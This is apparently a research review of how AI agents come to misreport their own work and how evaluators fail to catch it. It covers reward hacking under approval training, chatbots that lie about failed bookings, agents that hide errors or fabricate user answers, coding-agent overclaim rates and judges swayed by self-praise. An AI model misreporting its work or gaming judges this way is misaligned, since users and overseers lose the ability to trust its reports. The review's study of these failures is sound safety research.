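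As reinforcement learning continues, a model's honesty from earlier training may also come to depend more on what it expects to be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from early and late in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained versions of each to believe either that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership demands honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership demands finishing the task. The early checkpoint broke an explicit promise 40% of the time under the first belief and 24% under the second. The gap was much larger for the late checkpoint, which broke the promise only 9% of the time under the second belief. A test of whether the models would fabricate reports showed the same pattern.

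Developers may not notice during training that an agent has learned the wrong thing. If the work takes little effort, the agent may always do what it reports, so the reward never separates finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* explains that a model that had learned only to claim completion would behave the same as one that had learned to complete the task, until the work took more effort.

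Training can still be useful if it stops short of maximizing the score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophic outcomes by maximizing a fixed, imperfect objective, while an agent with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable ones. Their objectives score outcomes instead of reports, but training on a score of reports could also improve an agent's behavior at first and damage it later.

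*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in mathematics. The researchers trained a Gemini model to write solutions that a weaker Gemini model would accept as correct. The judge read only the visible solution and had no answer key. The trained model's accuracy rose from a little under 67% to a peak of about 73%, then declined while its reward kept rising. A developer with an answer key could have stopped training at the peak, but the researchers stress that most tasks that need such a judge have no equivalent of an answer key.

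### Raters who see only part of what happened

The four premises describe an extreme case, in which the score has no connection to the outcome. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a more general case in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's comparisons. In this case, people rate what they can observe instead of the full state.

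In their model, the agent produces a sequence of states s with a true return G(s), which is the total reward for what happened. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and has a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about how likely each possible sequence s′ is. Between two observations, the rater tends to prefer the one with the higher expected return under this belief. Standard training treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it learns the observed return:

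G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′

A policy π has an average true return, J(π), and an average observed return, J_obs(π). Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favors the policy with the highest J_obs. This result requires deterministic observations, meaning the same state always looks the same to the rater.

The difference between G_obs(s) and G(s) corresponds to the gap between a report's score and the actual welfare. Lang and colleagues divide it into two errors that are never negative:

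- Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. In overjustification, it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J. An agent that overjustifies gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting documenting past work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition involves intentions, so a policy can count as deceptive without any plan to deceive.

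Their Theorem 4.5 assumes deterministic observations. If a policy π_obs maximizes J_obs but isn't truly optimal, it must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly optimal policy π* that doesn't maximize J_obs.

For every policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Since π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, this difference must be larger for π_obs. Either its overestimation error is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as a lower bound, where the rater's error in favor of the worse policy must grow by at least as much as the true return falls.

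The theorem allows any belief B, including a very mistaken one. If the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. But raters rarely know exactly how the agent behaves, and training keeps changing its behavior.

### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its chips. The rater sees only the log. The return is 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, 11 if it installs CUDA successfully, and −4 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can also install CUDA with error messages switched off. The log then doesn't show a failure if one occurs, and the return for that failure is −4 − r, where r measures how much people dislike hidden errors.

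If the log ends after the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. Let p_H be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure. The observed return of this log is

(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

An error that appears in the log scores −4, so hiding it scores higher whenever 1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, or p_H < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, reporting the error scores higher only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a log showing no errors conceals a failure.

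Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, that r = 1, and that the rater thinks a quiet log is equally likely to mean either thing:

| Policy | True return J | Observed return J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the last policy, even though logging errors is actually better. This is deceptive inflation, because the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5.

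Greater suspicion prevents hiding, but it can also lead the agent to waste effort to avoid looking as if it had hidden a failure, which is called overjustification. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the best choice is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But if the rater is 90% sure that a quiet log means a hidden failure, stopping has an observed return of −4.4. Training then favors attempting the installation and logging any errors, which has a true return of −2.5.

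Lang and colleagues also tried to correct for the rater's limited view by including the rater's beliefs in training. In four small test cases with a simulated rater, standard training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. It failed in the case from the table above, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The rater's choices can't show how people value those two outcomes separately, so the learned values can still favor hiding errors. One of the three successes had a similar ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The correction also requires knowing what the rater believes, which is much harder with real people.

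Lang and colleagues' analysis leaves out agents that tell the rater what happened, as an agent does when it writes a report for a welfare predictor. They mention that an AI system managing someone's assets could falsely assure them that the assets are growing, but they set this case aside by assuming that observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. Their installation agent can suppress an error message, but it can't write a false message of success. If it could, and the rater believed it, the agent would get an observed return of 11 every time without even attempting the installation, compared with 4.5 for hiding errors.

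It seems possible to extend the model by treating the report as the only part of the state that the rater sees. The theorem's reasoning would still work, because the two errors would still account for the whole difference between J_obs and J. But the rater's belief would have to include how often such reports are false, and training would keep changing that frequency.

### Experiments that train on approval

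The closest experiments train language models on approval from people, or from models that stand in for people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for their choice, or to write programs. The rewards imitated human judgment. Programs earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. After training, people had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

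| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward probably caused the problem. The people judging these answers could see them in full and lacked only time, whereas someone who reads an agent's report may have no way to see the outcome.

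In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave a chatbot a booking tool that returned an error. Simulated users couldn't see the tool's output and tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds across the tasks in the study, even though the model had already been trained for safety and honesty and the new training explored only by random sampling.

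Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to discourage users from making them, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The booking tool didn't work, so the chatbot couldn't earn approval by completing a booking. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to lie about a failure, but it doesn't show that a model would lie when it could have done the work instead.

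*RLHS* measured how approval training affected users. In its main setting, a chatbot that could see the features of three products advised a simulated customer who couldn't. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while average utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. One trained chatbot told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the three televisions had it, when none did.

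Li and colleagues found a related problem in newer agents. They trained three small models to answer questions by searching, with access to a forbidden source of correct answers. The reward depended only on task success, not on whether the models used the forbidden source. Training raised use of that source from under 1% to nearly 100%, and the share of questions the models answered correctly without it fell to zero. The models lied about this, passing the result off as an ordinary search, in only 5% to 15% of cases. Training on two other tasks, shopping and role-play, produced no comparable jump in misconduct.

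*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what a computer environment would display after an agent's action, with a language model judge scoring its predictions. During training, the model began to insert statements such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions, because these raised its score. The model was predicting an environment's output, not reporting on its own work, but an agent could put the same sentences in a report.

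## How often agents misreport their own work

Agents in ordinary use also claim successes that their work doesn't support. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a software developer and then report what they did. Their actions leave a log, so researchers can check the report against it.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied agents' work reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's records support.

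### Overclaims in 435 reports

The researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. After they excluded texts that weren't work reports or that they couldn't classify, 435 reports remained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and log up to that point, and another verified the labels. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent had run no test, and they left claims unresolved when the available evidence couldn't settle them.

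Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one overclaim, and 57 contained three or more. Yang and colleagues tested a detector on 2,356 claims with definite labels, and the detector's published error rates imply that 484 of them, about one in five, were overclaims. The average report made about six of these claims, so it had several chances to include an overclaim.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a similar figure from a separate analysis of SWE-chat. A language model judged 4,788 sessions and found that the agent had oversold its work in 34.7% of them. Overselling meant giving a reasonable user too favorable a picture when the agent could easily have given an accurate one. The same judge found overselling in only 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own coding work. The users, tasks and models may all have differed, so neither figure is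 a general rate for coding agents.

SWE-chat is also an unusual sample because its developers work in public and chose to share their logs. It may miss sessions whose results the developer threw away. Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer a recent model, handled more than three quarters of the sessions that Transluce judged. Yang and colleagues present their 37.24% as a description of the reports they sampled, not as an estimate for the whole collection.

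### What the agents got wrong

To study the kinds of overclaim, the researchers used a different set of cases, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They found these among sessions that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had flagged for inaccurate self-reporting. They could classify 339 of the claims. For another 56, they couldn't tell from the records what state the work had been in.

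| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although some of the page's controls still lacked the new dropdown |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | Pending tasks rose "6 → 14", although the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | One audio component causes the silence, although no test had isolated it |
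| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The new version is "deployed and healthy", although the health check covered the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories.

In 110 of the overstated successes, the agent presented partial work as complete. In 71, it promised behavior that its code didn't deliver in at least one case the promise covered. In 56, it treated a successful step as proof of a further result. One agent tested a plugin against a simulated client. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it in the real program.

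The 69.3% figure is based on what users catch, which may differ from what agents get wrong. A user who reads that a problem is solved and then sees the same error has an obvious reason to object, but users could easily miss a wrong explanation of why a fix worked.

### "Done" and "All clean"

In one case, a developer asked an agent to update an outside contributor's pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project. The pull request tracked a branch, or line of changes, in the contributor's own copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done."

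But the agent had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main project, so the pull request hadn't changed. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent looked up the name of the branch that the pull request tracked and tried uploading to that name, but this had no effect either. It then discovered that it was using the wrong copy of the project. It uploaded the changes to the contributor's copy, and a final check showed that the pull request contained them and was ready to merge.

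Another agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and inconsistent formatting. The agent's command discarded all of Biome's output except lines containing the word "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." Other checks had succeeded, and the agent reported "All clean." The line only shows that Biome finished and changed nothing. Biome can print it along with a list of errors, which the filter would have hidden, so the agent had no basis for saying the code was clean. A later check found a formatting error.

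Both agents did real work, which is typical of the cases that Yang and colleagues describe. Coding agents usually do edit the files and run the tests, but they tend to make mistakes in their reports when they infer what that work achieved. Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. In one of these, the agent had built a tooltip and prepared a button to use it, but never added the tooltip to the button.

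The real work also makes an overclaim harder to spot, because a reviewer who doubts the word "Done" and checks the tests will find that they passed.

Agents sometimes invent information. Transluce describes one whose tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a particular choice. It then saved a list of the user's "decisions" in a file for other agents to follow. The user asked where the answers had come from. Transluce classed the case as severe, a category for flagrant conduct or serious consequences. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, so fabrication on this scale seems much rarer than ordinary overclaiming.

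### What an overclaim costs the user

Yang and colleagues followed 286 of the challenged cases to the point where work on the problem ended. Reaching that point took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user, 35 actions by the agent and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The median was 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of the cases took more than 32. These times leave out the pauses before the user's next message, so they don't measure how long people spent reading, testing and writing.

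Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. The figure was still 31% excluding the first complaint. The overclaim may not explain the whole difference, because the software was often still broken, which is frustrating in itself.

Nobody knows how much harm overclaims cause when users don't catch them. A developer may build on work that was never finished, and a second agent that takes over the project may treat the first agent's report as fact.

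### Checking claims against the log

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It reads a report and the preceding log, picks out the claims that the log could confirm or contradict, and judges each one, citing its evidence. The four categories guide what it looks for. It has no access to what happened after the report, such as a complaint from the user.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

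| Method | Macro-F1 | Overclaims found, out of 484 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 93.06% | 421 | 42 |
| Plain request | 80.42% | 289 | 78 |

In one report, the agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the mismatch and the plain request didn't. But FaithDetector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because nobody had checked for the file, even though a successful installation normally creates it.

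With the plain request, the model missed two fifths of the overclaims even though it had the whole log, so access to records isn't enough without a method for using them. The test doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's method helped, since the two procedures differ in several ways. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share some of the detector's mistakes.

### Is the problem growing?

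Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including the SWE-chat sessions. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, and their share rose between February 2025 and April 2026.

Agents did not necessarily become more likely to misreport, because the number of episodes per user message fell over the same period and other problems may have declined faster. Command-line sessions also came mostly from the later months, and inaccurate self-reports made up a larger share of episodes in those sessions (26.66%) than in sessions inside a code editor (20.36%). The increase was not statistically significant within either group alone. These data don't include misreports that no developer noticed.

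AI companies have started to measure honest reporting themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a classifier that searches reinforcement learning episodes for final reports that contradict what the model did. On training tasks shared across models, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

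Transluce's judge found overselling in 34.5% of the SWE-chat sessions that used Opus 4.6, nearly sixty times the rate Anthropic's classifier found for the same model. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic's classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, while Transluce's judge also counts unwarranted certainty, such as calling a feature verified when nobody has tested it. Training tasks also differ from developers' projects. A low rate in a system card therefore doesn't mean that users will rarely see overclaims.

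*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Digital Applied's commentary on an earlier system card, cites a test in which 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's coding summaries were dishonest, compared with 4.6% of Fable 5's. In Anthropic's simulated audits, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed task completion less often than earlier models did. It mentioned important facts about as reliably as other recent models, but it was more willing to assert something false when instructed to and the harm seemed low.

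OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior, but the overview gives no separate figure for honest reporting.

Newer models seem to make fewer blatantly false reports. No one appears to have repeated the claim-by-claim comparison with the strongest models of late 2026, so it isn't clear whether the subtler overclaims have also declined.

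### Did training cause this?

These studies observe agents only after training, so they don't show that training on reports caused the overclaims. To test the cause, someone would have to train the same model with and without a reward for its reports, then compare how often each version overclaims on the same tasks.

Tang and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that current rewards favor working code and responses that announce completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure. Their data don't test this idea, and the log showed no cause for about 48% of the inaccurate self-reports. Yang and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis that should be tested in a training experiment.

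Many of the cases look like plain errors. The agent that counted 14 tasks instead of 10 had nothing obvious to gain. The agent that reported "All clean" may have misread a line of output.

Overstated success may predominate because the figure comes from claims that users challenged, rather than because of a reward. Agents that made only random mistakes might underrate their work about as often as they overrated it, but users have little reason to challenge an agent for being too modest, so the challenged claims could still be mostly overstatements. Yang and colleagues don't break down the overclaims in their random sample by category, so that sample can't settle which explanation is right.

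Honest mistakes can also skew toward false reports of success, because an agent usually stops and writes its report when it believes it has finished. An agent that wrongly believes the work has failed will probably keep going and may discover its mistake, while one that wrongly believes the work has succeeded will usually stop and report success. False successes would then outnumber false failures even if nobody had rewarded the agent for sounding successful.

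Few cases contain clear evidence that the agent knew its claim was false. Transluce's severe category includes cases where the agent wrote in its reasoning that a claim was false, and the whole category covers only 1.8% of sessions. Some agents may have known without showing it in the transcript. Even proof that an agent lied wouldn't show where it had learned to do so.

The falling rates in Anthropic's system card are evidence against the simplest version of the training explanation, that more reinforcement learning always produces more false reports. But a developer that measures false reports can also train against them, which could explain the falling rates.

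Training can also reward honest mistakes, as when a faulty sensor earned the robot a high score. Reading one line of output is quicker than doing a full check, so if "All clean" scores the same after either, training would favor reading the one line, and the agent would make more honest mistakes.

### From code to welfare

The rates don't carry over to reports about people's welfare. A care robot might do better than a coding agent, because reporting correctly that it served tea is easier than predicting how a database will behave. It might also do worse, because its mistakes are harder to notice. A developer can restart a program and see the same error, but the son who reads the robot's report about Mrs. Hale may live in another city, where he can't easily check it.

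That difference matters because agents rarely correct themselves unprompted. Among the episodes of all kinds that Tang and colleagues could see resolved, the agent fixed the problem without prompting in 3% and after the developer objected in 91%.

The habit of treating a finished step as proof of a result seems more likely to carry over, because it isn't specific to software and agents also claim false successes in simulated customer service. Suppose the robot installs a rail in Mrs. Hale's bathroom, tests that it holds 100 kilograms, and writes that she can now use the bathroom safely. The robot did install and test the rail, but it has never seen her use it.

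A tool like FaithDetector could flag that sentence because the log doesn't support it, but couldn't determine whether the sentence is true. In software, the log often contains the answer, such as which branch received the changes, although 56 of the 395 challenged claims remained unresolved. The robot's log can show that it installed a rail, but not whether Mrs. Hale feels safer or is in less pain. A robot that had to support every claim from its log would write mostly about its own actions, but a welfare predictor needs to know how those actions affected her.

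Checking each claim also doesn't reveal omissions like the one in the tea report, and Transluce's judges had more trouble catching omissions than false claims.

The share of reports with an overclaim also doesn't measure how far off the scores would be. Miscounting the items on Mrs. Hale's shopping list would hardly affect a welfare score, while falsely reporting that she did not fall raises it by 8 points in the earlier example. Nobody seems to have tested which real overclaims raise a welfare predictor's scores.

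## Evaluators that take the report at its word

An overclaim raises a score only if the evaluator fails to notice it. Several studies have tested how well language models judge agents' work. These judges should have an easier job than a welfare predictor because most of them see a record of the work as well as the agent's account of it.

### False success in customer service and app tasks

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success, where an agent says it has completed a task but the system's state shows it hasn't. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of this.

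Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service in which a program plays the customer. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark compares the final state of the environment with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed this test. Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. A message that claimed a completed action ("has been processed") and admitted no problem counted as a false success. One that only admitted a problem, or passed the customer to a human, counted as an honest failure. In a sample of 200, 91.5% of these labels matched human labels.

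| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. About 6% of all runs ended in a false success. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The latter reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking.

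In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani hypothesizes that this may have discouraged false claims. But telecom was the only domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in other ways.

The second set of runs came from AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani analyzed 1,879 failed runs with such a record, and the agent had written "success" in 75.8% of them. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o, and Advani included only the two agent designs that ever reported failure. Those designs also stopped without recording anything in 1,042 runs. Counting these as failures too lowers the share of false successes to about 49%.

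### How well the judges did

Advani then had five language models judge roughly 200 customer service runs, about half false successes and half genuine. Each model classified whether the agent had completed the task and rated its own confidence in that judgment, and Advani converted these answers into a suspicion score.

The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

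| Judge | Full transcript | Without the closing message | Without any of the agent's messages | With the task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

No judge exceeded 0.65 under any of Advani's instructions, which also included a checklist, a turn-by-turn review and a warning that agents sometimes claim to have finished when they haven't. The judges were still unreliable when given the task specification (last column), which lists the actions the agent should have taken. Even the agent didn't know these.

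Advani's explanation is that the judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs with words such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion than runs in which the agent admitted failure. That comparison is weak evidence of a bias, because "I'm unable to process this refund" is good evidence that the task wasn't completed.

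Without the closing message, four judges improved by no more than 0.076, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. With about 100 runs of each kind, differences this small could be chance. If the closing message were the main problem, removing it should have helped much more. The judges still did poorly when they saw only the customer's requests, the agent's actions and the results. They apparently had trouble working out from the record whether the agent had done the task, with or without its closing message.

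A smaller test isolates the effect of wording. Advani took transcripts in which an agent honestly reported failure and had GPT-4o rewrite only the closing message, turning it into a confident report of success. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. An agent rewarded by either judge would therefore sometimes have gained by reporting a failure as a success.

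For the app tasks, three judges read the list of commands each agent had sent, and the best AUROC was 0.54. This low score is only weak evidence that the judges performed badly, because Advani compared false successes with honest failures and asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task. The correct answer was no in every case, so a perfect judge would have treated both groups alike and scored about 0.5.

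### Classifiers that count words

Much simpler programs separated false from genuine successes better than the judges did. They count the words and two-word phrases in a text, give less weight to those that appear in most texts, and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. On customer service tasks that were not in their training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 from the closing message alone, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

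For the app tasks, Advani applied the same method to the sequence of commands and got 0.95. A sequence with many requests to read data and none to change it was a sign of false success. But the 0.95 can't fairly be compared with the judges' 0.54, because this classifier learned to tell false successes from honest failures and the judges had not been asked to do that.

The classifiers also had an advantage in customer service because they learned from labelled runs and the judges didn't. Advani defined false success by phrases in the closing message, so a classifier could do well partly by recognizing those phrases. Two checks suggest that phrase recognition doesn't fully explain the result. Removing the 30 most predictive features hardly changed it, and a classifier that never saw the closing message still reached 0.92, though in an easier test where the same tasks could appear in training.

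One of Advani's comparisons exaggerates the difference between the classifier and the best judge. The classifier caught 72% of the false successes by flagging 10% of runs, while the judge caught 13%. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. A judge that flags a tenth of such a set can't catch more than about 22% of the false successes, even if it makes no mistakes. AUROC doesn't depend on these proportions, so the fairer comparison is the classifier's AUROC of 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

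Advani recommends the classifiers for choosing which runs a person should review. Half of the runs flagged at the 10% rate were false alarms, and classifiers trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or vice versa, scored only 0.67 to 0.70. The classifiers would also make a poor reward, because an agent could learn to avoid the telltale phrases and keep making false claims.

### Training that teaches self-praise

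If a judge rewards claims of success, training can teach a model to make them. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) reported an early case in *SALMON*, where they trained a chatbot with a reward model that scores answers according to written principles. In preliminary experiments, the chatbot often praised its own answers.

Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly praise could sway the reward model. On ordinary pairs of answers, the model matched people's preferences 72.1% of the time. That fell to 17.3% when the researchers added a few sentences of praise, evidently to the worse answer in each pair, calling the response "helpful, natural, accurate, and safe".

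The researchers then gave the reward model another principle, that the AI should avoid commenting on its own response. Agreement on the altered pairs rose to 89.8%, higher than on ordinary pairs, probably because the reward model could now use the praise to identify the worse answer. With the new principle, the reward model scored 69.8% on ordinary pairs, so the fix did little harm there, but it depended on the researchers first noticing the self-praise.

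The same problem appeared in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, where the model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions of what a computer would display. The judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality and consistency, and the assurances raised these ratings without making the predictions more accurate.

The paper's account of its reinforcement learning describes three countermeasures:

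- For some of the training examples, a program checked the prediction and gave it either full marks or none. The judge's ratings and the program's results counted in a ratio of 9 to 1.
- The judge's instructions distinguished types of content. Where only one output could be correct, the prediction had to match it exactly, and praise earned nothing.
- Another program extracted the predicted display from the rest of the model's output, so that the judge never saw any self-praise in the model's reasoning.

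The account doesn't give separate figures for how much each of these helped. The first two also depend on recordings of what real computers displayed, and a welfare predictor has nothing comparable.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied the process under controlled conditions by deliberately biasing a judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained self-praise, trained a small model on the total, and tracked the score without the bonus separately. On instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit the bonus at around step 478. After that, its reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

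Training with the bonus also lowered the model's score on an ordinary benchmark of health questions. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. Wang and colleagues introduced the bias themselves, so the experiment shows what training can do with such a bias but not how common it is in real judges.

Training can also exploit an unaltered judge, though it doesn't always. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a Gemma model trained on school math problems and rewarded when a judge accepted its solutions. Before training, the judge accepted 65% of the solutions, although only 24% were correct. One round of training raised acceptance to between 81% and 86% in three of five repetitions and lowered it in the other two. The share of correct solutions stayed between 23% and 25% throughout.

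### Persuasive text with no content

Praise alone can fail to sway an evaluator. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested programs that return the same text whatever the question. They had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive texts, some of which claimed to be accurate, relevant and complete. They submitted these to AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4-1106-preview, compares two answers to each of 805 instructions. The judge preferred the persuasive texts less than 1% of the time. Texts designed to confuse the judge about the format of its input won far more often, but they did so by exploiting a technical weakness, not by persuasion.

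This result is reassuring about empty boasts, but less so about false reports. The judge had the instruction and a real answer for comparison, so it could easily detect that a fixed text did not answer the instruction. In the SALMON test, praise attached to a real answer did work. "Mrs. Hale did not fall today" is specific and on topic, and a welfare predictor has no competing account to compare it with.

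Judges also differ widely in what they accept. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave seven judges 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answers to math problems. One judge accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of the problems, while others accepted some kinds on more than 60%.

Lyu and colleagues then trained a small model against these judges to find out which weaknesses it would exploit. Initially, the model wrote such answers too rarely for training to reinforce them, so the researchers first taught it to produce each kind some of the time. It then exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, and never on easy ones. In all 12, it started with the kind of answer that had the highest exposure, meaning how often the model already wrote it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

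By that measure, assurances of success would be more dangerous than strange strings of symbols. Agents already write such assurances all the time, so training doesn't have to discover them. It might still reinforce them even if the judge accepted them only occasionally. The finding about difficulty also applies, because when a model rarely succeeds honestly, an accepted false answer stands out more from its other attempts and training reinforces it more strongly.

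### What newer judges notice

The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than the judges Advani tested. Newer studies have more mixed results, partly because their judges are given different information.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests how an agent's running commentary on its own work affects the judges evaluating it. The researchers took 800 recorded attempts at web tasks and rewrote only the agent's reasoning, leaving its actions and the screenshots unchanged. They then compared how often nine judges accepted failed attempts before and after the change. In GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, reasoning that only sounded more competent raised the rate of wrong acceptances by 5 to 10 percentage points, so tone had some effect, as it does in moral and welfare judgments. Reasoning that invented progress raised the rate by 20 to 30 points.

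Invented progress misled some judges less than others. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, it raised wrong acceptances by about 7.5 points, and a warning not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase to 3. The same warning reduced GPT-4o's increase from 27 points to 18. All of these judges could see the screenshots, which showed what had happened.

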